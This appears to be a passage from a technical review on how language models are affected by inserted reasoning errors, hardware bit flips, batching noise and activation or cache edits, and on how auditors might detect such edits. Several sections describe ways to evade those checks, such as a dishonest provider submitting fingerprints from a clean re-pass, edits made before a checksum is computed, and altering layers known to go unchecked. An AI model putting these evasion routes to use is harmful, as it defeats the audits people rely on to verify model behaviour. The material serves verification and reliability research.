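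Adding a few words to the text can also help a model recover. Adding "Wait" after the change raised recovery by a few percentage points in many conditions, and by about 20 points when an unrelated chain of thought had replaced an early step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserts a confidence rating into the text. A rating of 10% led to more corrections than a high rating in all four models tested, with gains from 3.7 points in Mistral to 22.5 points in Phi-4. Telling the model to re-examine the steps when confidence was low raised the correction rate further.

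Models sometimes recover from an error without correcting it in their reasoning, so the reasoning alone can suggest that the error persisted. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. In 55 to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, the reasoning of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed wrong but the final answer was right. The models corrected their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases.

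### When a wrong step takes hold

Phan and colleagues found that the models recovered far less often from errors they made themselves. Without inserted errors, the 8B model's reasoning reached a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of those. This is probably because the model's own errors cluster on problems it can't solve, while errors were also inserted into many problems it can solve.

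Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the role of difficulty. They altered one step in solutions that had led to the right answer, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the new answer was wrong:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
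| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, automatic labels showed Gemma following the error in 44% of continuations. That figure is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample found 24%. They found lower rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). The contrast between tasks is clearest when only numbers were altered, which led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. The model mostly solved easy problems without using the altered step, but needed the written result to continue on hard ones.

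The position of the error also matters. Across all tasks, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through, but 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the model trained for reasoning, followed the fewest errors on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

Reasoning models are much more vulnerable when the misleading text comes first. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a single wrong first step typically lowers accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4%, though the largest model tested, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues began the reasoning with longer passages, some of which solved a different question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. The larger models could almost always identify an irrelevant passage when asked,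 but they tended to continue it when it appeared as their own reasoning. With short irrelevant passages, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, so the greater number of restarts in Llama-3.3-70B doesn't mean that larger models recover better in general.

Telling these models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 points, far less than the instruction did for steered Llama. Yang and colleagues' examples may explain the small effect. In 29 of the 30 failures they read, the model stopped to reconsider but checked only its current line of reasoning and didn't identify the problem as irrelevant. The models in von Recum and colleagues' study usually had some of their own correct reasoning in the context before the error, which they could return to.

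Even a rejected error can influence what follows. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a wrong draft and told them to check it before solving the problem afresh. On a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, one draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 78% to 42%. The new solutions also resembled the draft in structure, and performance still dropped substantially when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. GPT-5 and two Gemini models lost at most about six points on competition mathematics. *Pigeonholing* (2026) finds a similar effect in multiple-choice questions, where over 75% of wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context.

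Some of this may be the model copying a stated answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), an 8B model answered correctly 98.7% of the time after corrupted reasoning that ended with the correct answer. Yang and colleagues' full-length wrong passages end with a wrong answer, so their effect may be weak evidence about the influence of the earlier steps. Jia and Mu's altered numbers are better evidence that a model builds on a wrong intermediate result.

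Errors can also cause more errors over a conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) had models keep a running total and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and removing the earlier turns also helped the models that answered directly. An error in the text can therefore lose its influence if the model recalculates the result from the original inputs.

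## Random bit flips in activations and in the stored context

A stray particle or an ageing chip can flip one bit in a number a model is using, and generation continues without any warning. The model can reread and correct a wrong step in its written reasoning, but the hardware fault itself leaves no text to reread. Such a fault is an edit with no intended direction, so it shows how far an arbitrary change to a model's state can spread.

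The effect of a bit flip depends on which number it changes. An activation belongs to one token at one layer, so a flip there is a very small single-position edit. A flip in a stored key or value resembles cache steering, since every later token can read the altered entry. A flip in one of the model's weights is more like every-token steering, because it alters the computation of every token from then on.

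### One flipped bit at three points in an answer

Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial, at a random place in a random layer, in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They ran ten trials for each question on 13 tasks.

Their software splits the start of generation into two passes. In the first, the model reads the prompt, and the software keeps only the resulting cache. In the second, the model processes the last prompt token by itself and predicts the first token of the answer. The fault can occur in either pass or at a random later step. These are the average accuracies of the three models with faults in activations:

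| Task | No fault | While reading the prompt | At the first generated token | At a later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.48% | 41.99% |
| MBPP (code) | 36.42% | 35.19% | 34.59% | 36.17% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.22% | 60.39% | 59.97% | 60.47% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 23.33% | 22.26% | 21.75% | 22.08% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 83.71% | 82.81% | 79.47% | 83.71% |

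Faults that occurred while the model generated its first token did the most harm on all five tasks. They occur at the last prompt token, the position that Zhu and Zhu steer, where a change affects both the first word and the stored context. On BoolQ the first word is the whole answer, so a later fault can't change the answer.

A fault during the first pass can reach the answer only through the cache, because the software discards everything else from that pass. Such faults still lowered the HumanEval score by 2.25 points. The small loss from later faults on HumanEval is partly an artefact of letting the models write up to 512 tokens, because for a short program the randomly chosen step often falls in a part of the output that doesn't matter.

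Flips in weights reduced accuracy on coding tasks more. Accuracy on HumanEval fell to 38.23% when the flip occurred while the model processed the prompt and to 37.43% when it occurred at the first generated token. The altered weight keeps affecting the model for the rest of the answer, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of a one-time edit.

The average losses are small because most flips have no effect and only a few do serious damage. The models stored their numbers in float16, a 16-bit format. It has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set the scale and ten mantissa bits that hold the digits. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. When Huang and colleagues flipped only that bit while Phi processed BoolQ prompts, accuracy dropped from 84.00% to 62.79%. If one flip in sixteen hits that bit and the others are harmless, the average loss should be about 1.3 points,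 and the measured loss for random bits was 1.29. This estimate is rough because accuracy with flips at the other bits ranged from 80.46% to 92.89%, sometimes well above the fault-free score.

### Layers and steps where a fault matters most

Huang and colleagues also varied the layer of the fault, keeping it at the first generated token. Phi's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, was 81.26% to 82.21% for faults in any of the first 29 layers and 80.16% to 80.39% for faults in the last three. The other models showed a similar decline over the last three or four layers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, in which later layers can dampen a fault from an earlier one. Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers partly cancel one another's contributions is consistent with this explanation. But the layer test scores one-word answers, so it measures only the fault's effect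 on the next token, not how the altered stored entries affect a longer text.

Within the last layer, faults did the most harm at the final step of the MLP, which compresses a long vector back to the length of the residual stream. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy to between 72% and 77% in the three models. Faults in the step that expands the vector did the least harm. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while compression concentrates it. Another possible reason is that the compressing step's output goes straight into the residual stream, with nothing in between to limit it.

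For longer answers, Huang and colleagues placed faults at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of Phi's solutions to GSM8K and HumanEval problems. Early faults were harder to recover from. They then took a single GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps the final answer was almost always right, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. They think these steps produce words that anchor the reasoning, such as a number used in the calculation. A step could also be sensitive because two candidates for the next word are almost tied, but they did not report the margins between candidates at these two steps.

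### How rounding alone can change a word

Near ties are easiest to study with a disturbance that occurs in ordinary use. Servers usually process several requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the result because precision is limited. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer mantissa bits than float16. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

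Such a difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied candidates. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how closely such reversals follow the margin. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16 on the same text alone and in batches of 32, and compared the preferred next token at 32,640 positions. It changed at 62 positions, all with a margin below 0.05 nats. Only 4.3% of positions had a margin that small, and the preferred token changed at just 4.4% of those. The results did not change when they repeated the run with the text alone.

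The typical noise was eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, because the gaps between neighbouring numbers are eight times wider. Over another 32,640 positions, the most likely token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in 32-bit precision.

A change that is rare at any one step becomes likely over a whole answer. In a version of the model trained on GSM8K solutions, the preferred token changed at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or 0.66%. The average answer had 119 tokens. If the chance of a change were the same at every step, 54% of answers would contain at least one, and 53.8% did. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to keep its two leading candidates further apart. The number of steps with a change fell to 128, and the share of answers with a change fell to 38.1%, which supports the view that the gap between the candidates affects how often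 the preferred token changes. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

Larger models show similar rates. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, counting only steps where both runs still had the same preceding text. In four of the models, the other run's token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about a tenth of these tokens ranked below the top 50, so near ties don't explain every change.

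The same pattern appears in text classifiers, which assign a label in a single pass and generate no text. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found that differences in arithmetic changed the label only where the two leading classes were nearly tied. For generated text, Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes. In bfloat16, more than 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to MATH500 problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision.

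If an experiment compares texts generated with and without an edit, and the two runs use different batches, many of the texts will differ even when the edit has no effect. The experimenter needs to keep the batch the same or measure how often the texts differ without any edit.

### Whether a fault can spread without changing a word

Huang and colleagues argue that a fault in an activation affects only one pass through the model, except through what it leaves in the prompt's cache. If the fault doesn't change the current token, they write, "subsequent decoding proceeds normally without any further error propagation". Their exception for the prompt should also cover every later token, because its keys and values are cached too. They note elsewhere that activation faults reach the cache during normal execution.

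Deliberate edits show that altered cache entries can affect later words even when the current word stays the same. Huang and Liu's edit to one neuron left the first digit of an answer unchanged but altered the second. In *Beyond the Readout*, an edit that kept the first digit raised the probability of a different second digit to 0.737. When the edit came from an unrelated number with the same first digit, that probability reached only 0.020. The cache carried something from the edit in both cases, but the outcome depended on what the edit contained. A random fault has no such content, so these experiments show that a fault can't be assumed harmless just because the current word is unchanged, but they don't show how often such faults change later words.

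Chu and colleagues measured a disturbance that is closer to a random fault. They compared the stored keys and values of a request in a batch of eight with those from a reference run whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. The entries differed well before any word did, but the differences stayed roughly the same size until the first changed word, where those in the last layer jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. This jump is expected because the two caches hold entries for different words at that position.

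The difference stays at a constant level even though batching adds new rounding differences at every step, on top of any carried over from the cache. This is good evidence against runaway growth, but weaker evidence against slow growth. Chu and colleagues report a typical slope of no more than 0.007 per token for the keys, which would add up to 0.7 over 100 tokens. In two of the five models, that increase is larger than the typical difference before the first changed word.

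They also repaired the cache at each point where batching changed a word, restoring the reference word and its keys and values but leaving the small differences at earlier positions. In the four models tested, the whole answer then matched the reference, with an average of 0.93 to 2.35 repairs per answer. So the remaining differences didn't move the text steadily further from the reference, although in some answers another word changed later and needed its own repair.

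For small disturbances, Huang and colleagues' statement reasonably approximates what a reader would see. The altered entries remain in the cache, but they usually have no visible effect unless the model reaches another near tie. A flipped exponent bit can change the cached values far more than rounding does, and none of these studies followed such a change from token to token.

### A flipped bit in a prompt that many requests share

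Huang and colleagues tested the stored context directly by putting faults in the cache. On ARC, accuracy fell by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 points in Phi, less than with faults in the weights. Keys and values were about equally sensitive, but layers differed more. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9. They suspect that some layers store more important parts of the context, but the pattern changed with the task and the model.

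Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied a case where one fault can affect many answers. Applications often start every request with the same instructions. To save work, the server computes the keys and values of those instructions once, stores them in blocks of 16 tokens, and lets every request read the same copy. The researchers used six such blocks with Qwen3-8B. The values in these blocks consist of about 3.5 million numbers. They flipped one bit in one of these numbers in software and compared the answers before and after. Repeated runs without a flip gave identical answers.

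They used 30 randomly chosen numbers and flipped either the top mantissa bit, which changes a number by a quarter to a half, or the sign. The two gave almost the same results. These are the figures for the mantissa bit:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python functions) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
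| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

The flip at first acts only through the stored values and changes none of the words in the prompt, yet it altered about one in eight correct programs. This is the clearest evidence that a fault can spread without first changing a token.

How often answers change probably depends in part on their length. A trivia answer has a few words, while a solution to an MMLU-Pro question can run to 1,024 tokens, with many points where the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied. The effect of a change depends on how much freedom the task leaves. A program can use a different variable name and still pass its tests, and a solution can reach the same letter by different steps, but changing one word of a two-word trivia answer often makes it a different answer.

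The scoring affects these figures. On TriviaQA, the automatic check rejected some answers that differed only in wording, and Yamamoto and Matsuura judged from their own reading that 47% of changes did harm. On MMLU-Pro, 303 of the 659 harmful cases were answers that never closed the required tag, so only about 2.1% of correct answers became wrong answers in the required format. The harm on MBPP+ comes from just four problems. All these rates cover only answers that were correct before the flip. A flip may also turn some wrong answers right, so the rates do not measure net loss of accuracy.

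By contrast, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent data corruption, the standard category for faults that alter the output without a warning. This definition doesn't distinguish between a program with a renamed variable and one that fails its tests.

### Why changes and harm fall on different questions

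Yamamoto and Matsuura looked for features that predict which answers will change and which will become wrong. For each question, they recorded the smallest margin in the original answer and counted how many of 16 randomly sampled answers were wrong. The smallest margin better predicted which answers would change on every task except MMLU-Pro, where nearly every answer changed under at least one flip. The number of wrong samples better predicted which answers would become wrong, except on TriviaQA, where most of the answers that changed also became wrong.

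They called a question *fragile* if any of its 16 sampled answers was wrong. Nearly all the harm fell on those questions:

| Task | Share of tests on fragile questions | Harmful cases on fragile questions | Harm rate, fragile | Harm rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 7.5% | 20 of 20 | 3.9% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 11% | 204 of 204 | 2.8% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50% | 627 of 659 | 7.3% | 0.37% |

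Sampling and a flipped bit can both make the model take the second most likely word at some point and continue from there. This is harmless if the model gets the right answer from almost any starting phrase. A question is fragile if some of the model's usual paths lead to a mistake, because a changed word may put it on one of them. On MMLU-Pro, the text of the answer changed in 73% of tests on fragile questions and 55% of tests on the others. About one in ten of these changes did harm on the fragile questions, compared with about one in 150 on the others.

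The 16 samples also miss some questions that the model answers unreliably. A question that it gets right 95% of the time has a 44% chance of passing all 16. Some of the harm in the last column may therefore come from such questions.

In another test, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 medical questions to a model whose shared prompt told it to decline them. Flips of the mantissa bit changed 17% of the correct refusals and made 12 of 2,670 wrong, all on two of the questions. In these 12 cases, the model began by declining but then gave medical information, such as linking a stiff neck to sleeping position. A refusal's opening words therefore don't guarantee the rest of the refusal, though Zhu and Zhu's short edits suggest they make it likely.

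### A flipped bit compared with ordinary batching

Changing the batching without flipping a bit gives a baseline for how much of this is specific to the fault. It altered 11% of the MBPP+ answers, compared with 13% for the flip, and made none of them wrong. We can infer little about harm from this, because even at the flip's rate of 0.29% we would expect fewer than one wrong answer among the 226 problems. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, batching made 1.5% of the answers wrong and the flip made 3.8% wrong. The flip therefore appears to be worse than everyday noise on harder questions, though Yamamoto and Matsuura had only one batching comparison per question and so no error range for the batching figure.

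Results for different bits also suggest that much of a flip's effect resembles rounding noise. In an earlier study, Yamamoto and Matsuura's *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), they flipped each of the 16 bits in turn and compared replies of up to 128 tokens to everyday requests:

| Bit flipped | Effect on the number | Replies that changed |
|---|---|---|
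| Lowest mantissa bit | Under 1% | 19.8% |
| Top mantissa bit | 25–50% | 42.7% |
| Sign | Reversed | 45.9% |
| Top exponent bit | Extreme or invalid value | 91.9% |

Flipping the highest mantissa bit changes a number 64 times as much as flipping the lowest, but it only about doubled the share of replies that changed. One possible reason is that even the smallest flip makes many later numbers round differently, which adds about as much noise as batching does. Only flips in the top exponent bit regularly reduced the text to repetition. Flips in the mantissa or the sign never did, and those replies showed no sign of a fault.

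### No fading over a hundred requests

In the earlier study, Yamamoto and Matsuura also tested whether the effect wears off. In each of 240 runs, they flipped one bit in the shared prompt's cache and then sent 100 requests, one after another, to Qwen3-8B or a DeepSeek model of the same size. The share of changed replies showed no significant trend over the 100 requests. With the top mantissa bit flipped, it averaged 52% in Qwen3-8B and 47% in the DeepSeek model.

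The trend was slightly negative in all seven conditions where it could be computed. This is weak evidence of fading, because every run appears to have used the same requests in the same order, and a few requests near the end that the altered number barely affects would pull all seven trends down. Fading is also unlikely because the server never rewrites a finished block, so the hundredth request reads the same altered number as the first.

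Each request that reuses the stored prompt starts at the same distance from the fault, so persistence across requests doesn't show whether the fault's influence weakens between the tenth and the thousandth token of one reply. Requests that used a different prompt were unaffected in all 120 tests.

The later study shows that a stored fault can gain influence within a request when the model processes more of the question after the flip. For some requests, most of the question was already cached before the flip, so only its last few tokens and the answer read the altered number. For others, the model processed the whole question after the flip, so the question's stored entries could change too. On TriviaQA, processing the whole question after the flip doubled the share of correct answers that changed, from 0.26% to 0.53%, and the share that became wrong rose from 0.16% to 0.31%. On MMLU-Pro,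 the share that changed rose only from 60% to 64%, with no clear increase in harm. As in Li's experiments with an edited field in a prompt, later tokens can pick up a change and pass it on.

Since the effect doesn't fade from one request to the next, the number of affected answers grows with the number of requests. At the measured rates, 1,000 programming requests that the model would have answered correctly would yield about 130 changed programs and three wrong ones. For questions like those in MMLU-Pro, the same number of requests would yield about 640 changed answers and 38 wrong ones. The count stops rising only when the server discards the block, or when a checksum reveals the altered bit and the server recomputes the block.

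## Checking afterwards whether an edit was made and what it did

Yamamoto and Matsuura could measure the damage from each bit flip because they made the flip themselves and kept the answers from before it. An auditor usually has neither advantage. To check whether someone edited one token's activations while a model wrote an answer, the auditor has at most four sources of evidence: the transcript, a clean re-run of the same text, a record of the model's internal states, and the model's own account.

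The transcript alone is weak evidence of whether an edit was made, because the unedited model could have written nearly any of the same words. Even wrong answers caused by a bit flip look like ordinary errors. Statistical tests can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but they require many answers. In one test from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the tester typically generates 100 reference answers per prompt. Such tests can expose a provider that edits every answer, but they can't detect an edit to a single answer.

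### Re-running the finished text

The auditor can pass the transcript through the unedited model and look up how likely each token was. This is half of a fixed-text re-run, since the other half requires applying the edit, which the auditor doesn't know. Processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating one, because the model can process the tokens in parallel.

Checking a small random sample of tokens would almost certainly miss a one-time edit. Suppose an edit strongly changed the probability of one token in a 2,400-token answer. A random sample of 24 tokens would have a 1% chance of including that token, and the sample would need 2,280 tokens to have a 95% chance. If the edit were repeated and affected 24 tokens, about as many as Vitenko's repeated edits did in an average answer, a 24-token sample would include at least one of them about 21% of the time.

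Checking only a random sample of an answer's tokens saves little computation. To check a token, the model has to process everything before it, and the last of 24 random tokens lies on average 96% of the way through the text. An auditor with too many answers to check should re-run some of them in full.

An unlikely token doesn't prove an edit, because a model that samples its words sometimes picks an unlikely one. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this uncertainty with a shared random seed. Common software picks a token by adding a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to the score ℓᵢ of each candidate and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can add the same random numbers and should get the same token. If the provider reports token c but the verifier gets token v, their method, Token-DiFR, measures the gap between the two in the verifier's run:

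δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

If an edit raised the score of c by 5 relative to v, the gap is at most 5. If the edit didn't change the word, the gap is zero. So this test would not detect Huang and Liu's edit on the held-out prompt, which shifted the balance between two digits but left the answer at 17.

Token-DiFR targets errors that affect a whole service. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on weights compressed to 4 bits, a cache compressed to 8 bits, a wrong seed and a slightly wrong temperature. They also simulated a bug that picked at random from the top candidates for 1% of tokens, or about 24 tokens in a 2,400-token answer. The method averages the gaps over many tokens and caps the largest ones. A single gap of 5 would raise the average over 2,400 tokens by only 0.002, so an auditor looking for a one-time edit should examine the largest gaps instead. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average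 missed one version of the bug, while measures that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it.

### Why an honest re-run doesn't match exactly

Rounding differences can make even an honest provider's answers differ from a re-run. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model that always took its most likely token gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens match, but a 2,400-token answer could contain more than 40 mismatches.

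A mismatch is therefore evidence of an edit only if it is larger than the mismatches in honest runs, and the auditor has to decide which runs to accept as honest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching between two common inference programs caused deviations about as large as compressing the cache to 8 bits. With a threshold that allows for both programs, weak edits would also go undetected.

The noise can grow as the text gets longer. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compared the largest final-layer values during generation with those in a re-run. The differences increased moderately at later tokens, which they attribute to errors compounding in the cache. An edit's trace in the cache is often already small soon after the edited token, so late in an answer it is hard to distinguish from noise, and the best place to look for it is the edited position itself.

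If the provider and the auditor use the same chip and software, with operations whose results don't depend on the batch, the auditor's re-run can match the original run exactly. Any difference would then be evidence that something had changed.

### Fingerprints of activations

Activations can reveal an edit even when it doesn't change the generated word. But the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B take 8,192 bytes per token, or about 20 MB for a 2,400-token answer, and storing all 32 layers would take about 630 MB. Several methods therefore store a small fingerprint of the activations, which a verifier compares with one from a re-run.

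TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest final-layer values for every 32 new tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale, or if their digits differ too much. Unaltered runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches in scale, and runs with an altered system prompt had at least 67. Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision that they tested, but each of these changes affects the whole answer. They did not test one-token edits, and they expect minor changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

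One fingerprint per 32 tokens is probably too coarse to detect a one-token edit. If the values came from every 32nd token, they would include the edited token about 3% of the time. If they came evenly from all 32 tokens, only about four would come from the edited token, too few to exceed the limit of 38.

Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies each activation by a random matrix to reduce it to a fingerprint of a few numbers. It can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens, though their main experiments don't include a one-token edit either. Recording a fingerprint at every token and checking each separately should be better suited to finding such an edit. With eight two-byte numbers per token, the fingerprints for a 2,400-token answer would total about 38 KB.

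A dishonest provider can defeat these checks by generating the answer with the edit, running the finished text through the unedited model, and submitting the fingerprints from that pass. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints show only that a text and its activations are consistent, not that the model generated the text in the normal way.

Requiring the provider to commit to a record early makes it harder to change the record later. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server logs the scores of the candidates at each choice, using about 1 KB per token. It sends the user a cryptographic commitment to this log with the answer, before anyone knows which answers an auditor will check. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues commit to activations in a similar way in *TensorCommitments* (2026), but note that a commitment doesn't establish where the numbers came from.

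Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider carried out each step of the computation correctly, but they are slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 73 days for 2,400 tokens. Auditors can save time by checking only some layers, as *NanoZK* (2026) allows. Checking six of 36 layers at random gives them a one-in-six chance of finding an alteration in a single layer. If the provider knows in advance which layers they will check, it can alter the others undetected.

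### What a log needs to contain

An operator who wants others to be able to check an edit can simply record it:

| Log entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every token in the context, including hidden instructions, and the edited position | An edit one token too late may have no effect |
| The layers, and the point within each layer | These determine which stored entries the edit can reach |
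| The vector itself, or the changes to keys and values | A rebuilt vector may differ from the original |
| The strength and how the software scales it | A strength of 1 can mean a fixed length or the length of the activation |
| Model version, software, chip, number format and batch | Rounding can change a word at a near tie |
| Temperature, limits on the candidates and random seed | Without the seed, a re-run will sample different words |
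| Which cache entries the server reused or recomputed, with checksums | A reused entry may contain an earlier edit, and a recomputed one may have lost it |

A record of the edit needs to include the vector itself, not just a description of how the operator made it. Vitenko kept the direction used in the experiments but not the written explanations behind it, and a later rebuild had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the original. At Vitenko's usual strength, the added vector is as long as the activation, so using the rebuilt direction at the same strength would change the edit by about 9% of the activation's length. Saving the vector would take only about 4 KB for this model.

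Saving the cache takes much more space. In Qwen3-8B, each block of 16 tokens takes up about 2.25 MiB, so a cache of 2,400 tokens needs about 340 MiB. Saving only a 32-byte checksum for each block would take under 5 KB. The auditor could use the checksums to verify a saved cache, but a recomputed cache would match them only if every bit were the same.

The auditor can use the log to repeat the edit and compare the results with any stored fingerprints. A match supports the log but doesn't show that it is complete, since the operator may have left out a second edit.

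To find out what the edit did, the auditor can generate many answers with and without it. One of each isn't enough, because sampling or rounding alone can make two runs diverge. Suppose the edited answer was a refusal. If 95 of 100 runs without the edit also refuse, the edit probably made little difference, but if only five do, it probably caused the refusal.

### How edited entries spread or disappear

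A server that reuses cached blocks can carry an edit into requests that nobody edited. Yamamoto and Matsuura explain that vLLM, a widely used serving program, finds each block by a hash computed from its tokens, the preceding block's hash, and a few optional labels. The hash does not cover the stored keys and values, so an edited block has the same hash as a clean one, and a later request with the same tokens can receive the edited version.

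How far the edit spreads depends on its position. An edit in a shared system prompt could reach every request that uses that prompt. An edit to the last token of a 103-token prompt falls in the seventh block, which is full only after the model has generated nine more tokens. Another request can reuse that block only if it contains the same prompt and the same nine tokens, as the next turn of the same conversation would. An operator can keep edited blocks separate with a *cache salt*, an optional label that becomes part of the hash.

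The edit can also disappear without any change to the transcript. When the server needs space, it discards the cached blocks that have gone unused the longest. If the conversation resumes, the server recomputes them from the text, normally without the edit. The edit can then affect later tokens only through whatever text it already changed.

In logs from one large cloud provider, cited by Yamamoto and Matsuura, 99% of blocks were reused for the last time within 97 seconds, while some system-prompt blocks remained in use for up to 1,200 minutes. An edit to a user's message may therefore be gone when the user returns after a long break, while an edit to a system prompt could last most of a day.

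Checksums can detect changes to blocks already in the cache. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's version, the server computes a checksum when it stores a block and checks the block against it before each reuse. If the block no longer matches, the server discards and recomputes it. The method detected all 120 injected bit flips, with no false alarms in those trials or in 3,000 requests without a flip.

The checks added too little overhead to measure when the server handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and graphics chip share memory. The overhead would be higher on ordinary servers, where each check would have to copy the block's data between the processor and the graphics chip. vLLM's developers declined the proposed patch because they considered such an attack implausible in current deployments.

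A checksum can't detect an edit made before the server stores the block. If someone steers the model while it processes a prompt, the server computes the checksum from the edited keys and values, so every later comparison succeeds. The check would detect cache steering only if the edit came after the server had computed the checksum. Even then, it would miss an edit made after the check but before the model read the block.

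### Asking the model

Researchers have also tested whether models can report edits to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the injection layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

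The injection ran from the line break before the question to the end of the reply, so it covered many tokens and was still active while the model answered. The explanation beforehand also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the matching concept to the activations before the forced word, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. Adding the concept after the word did not have a similar effect. Since the visible words were the same, the earlier edit must have influenced the answer through the cache. Lindsey's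 main text doesn't specify how many tokens before the forced word were edited.

A model's self-reports are risky evidence in an audit, because an edit that leads the model to write a word may also lead it to write later that it chose the word on its own.

In *Latent Introspection*, an injection over a whole earlier turn raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would answer "yes" when asked whether an injection had occurred from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could detect an injection, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Even with the document, if one conversation in 1,000 had such an edit, only about 5% of "yes" answers would be correct.

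The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that helps one model can make another less accurate. Qwen also did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the change as fine-tuning, which suggests that its answers can't show what kind of change was made. The signal was much stronger in Qwen's intermediate layers, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% before the last few layers reduced it, so an auditor with access to those layers could learn more from them than from the reply.

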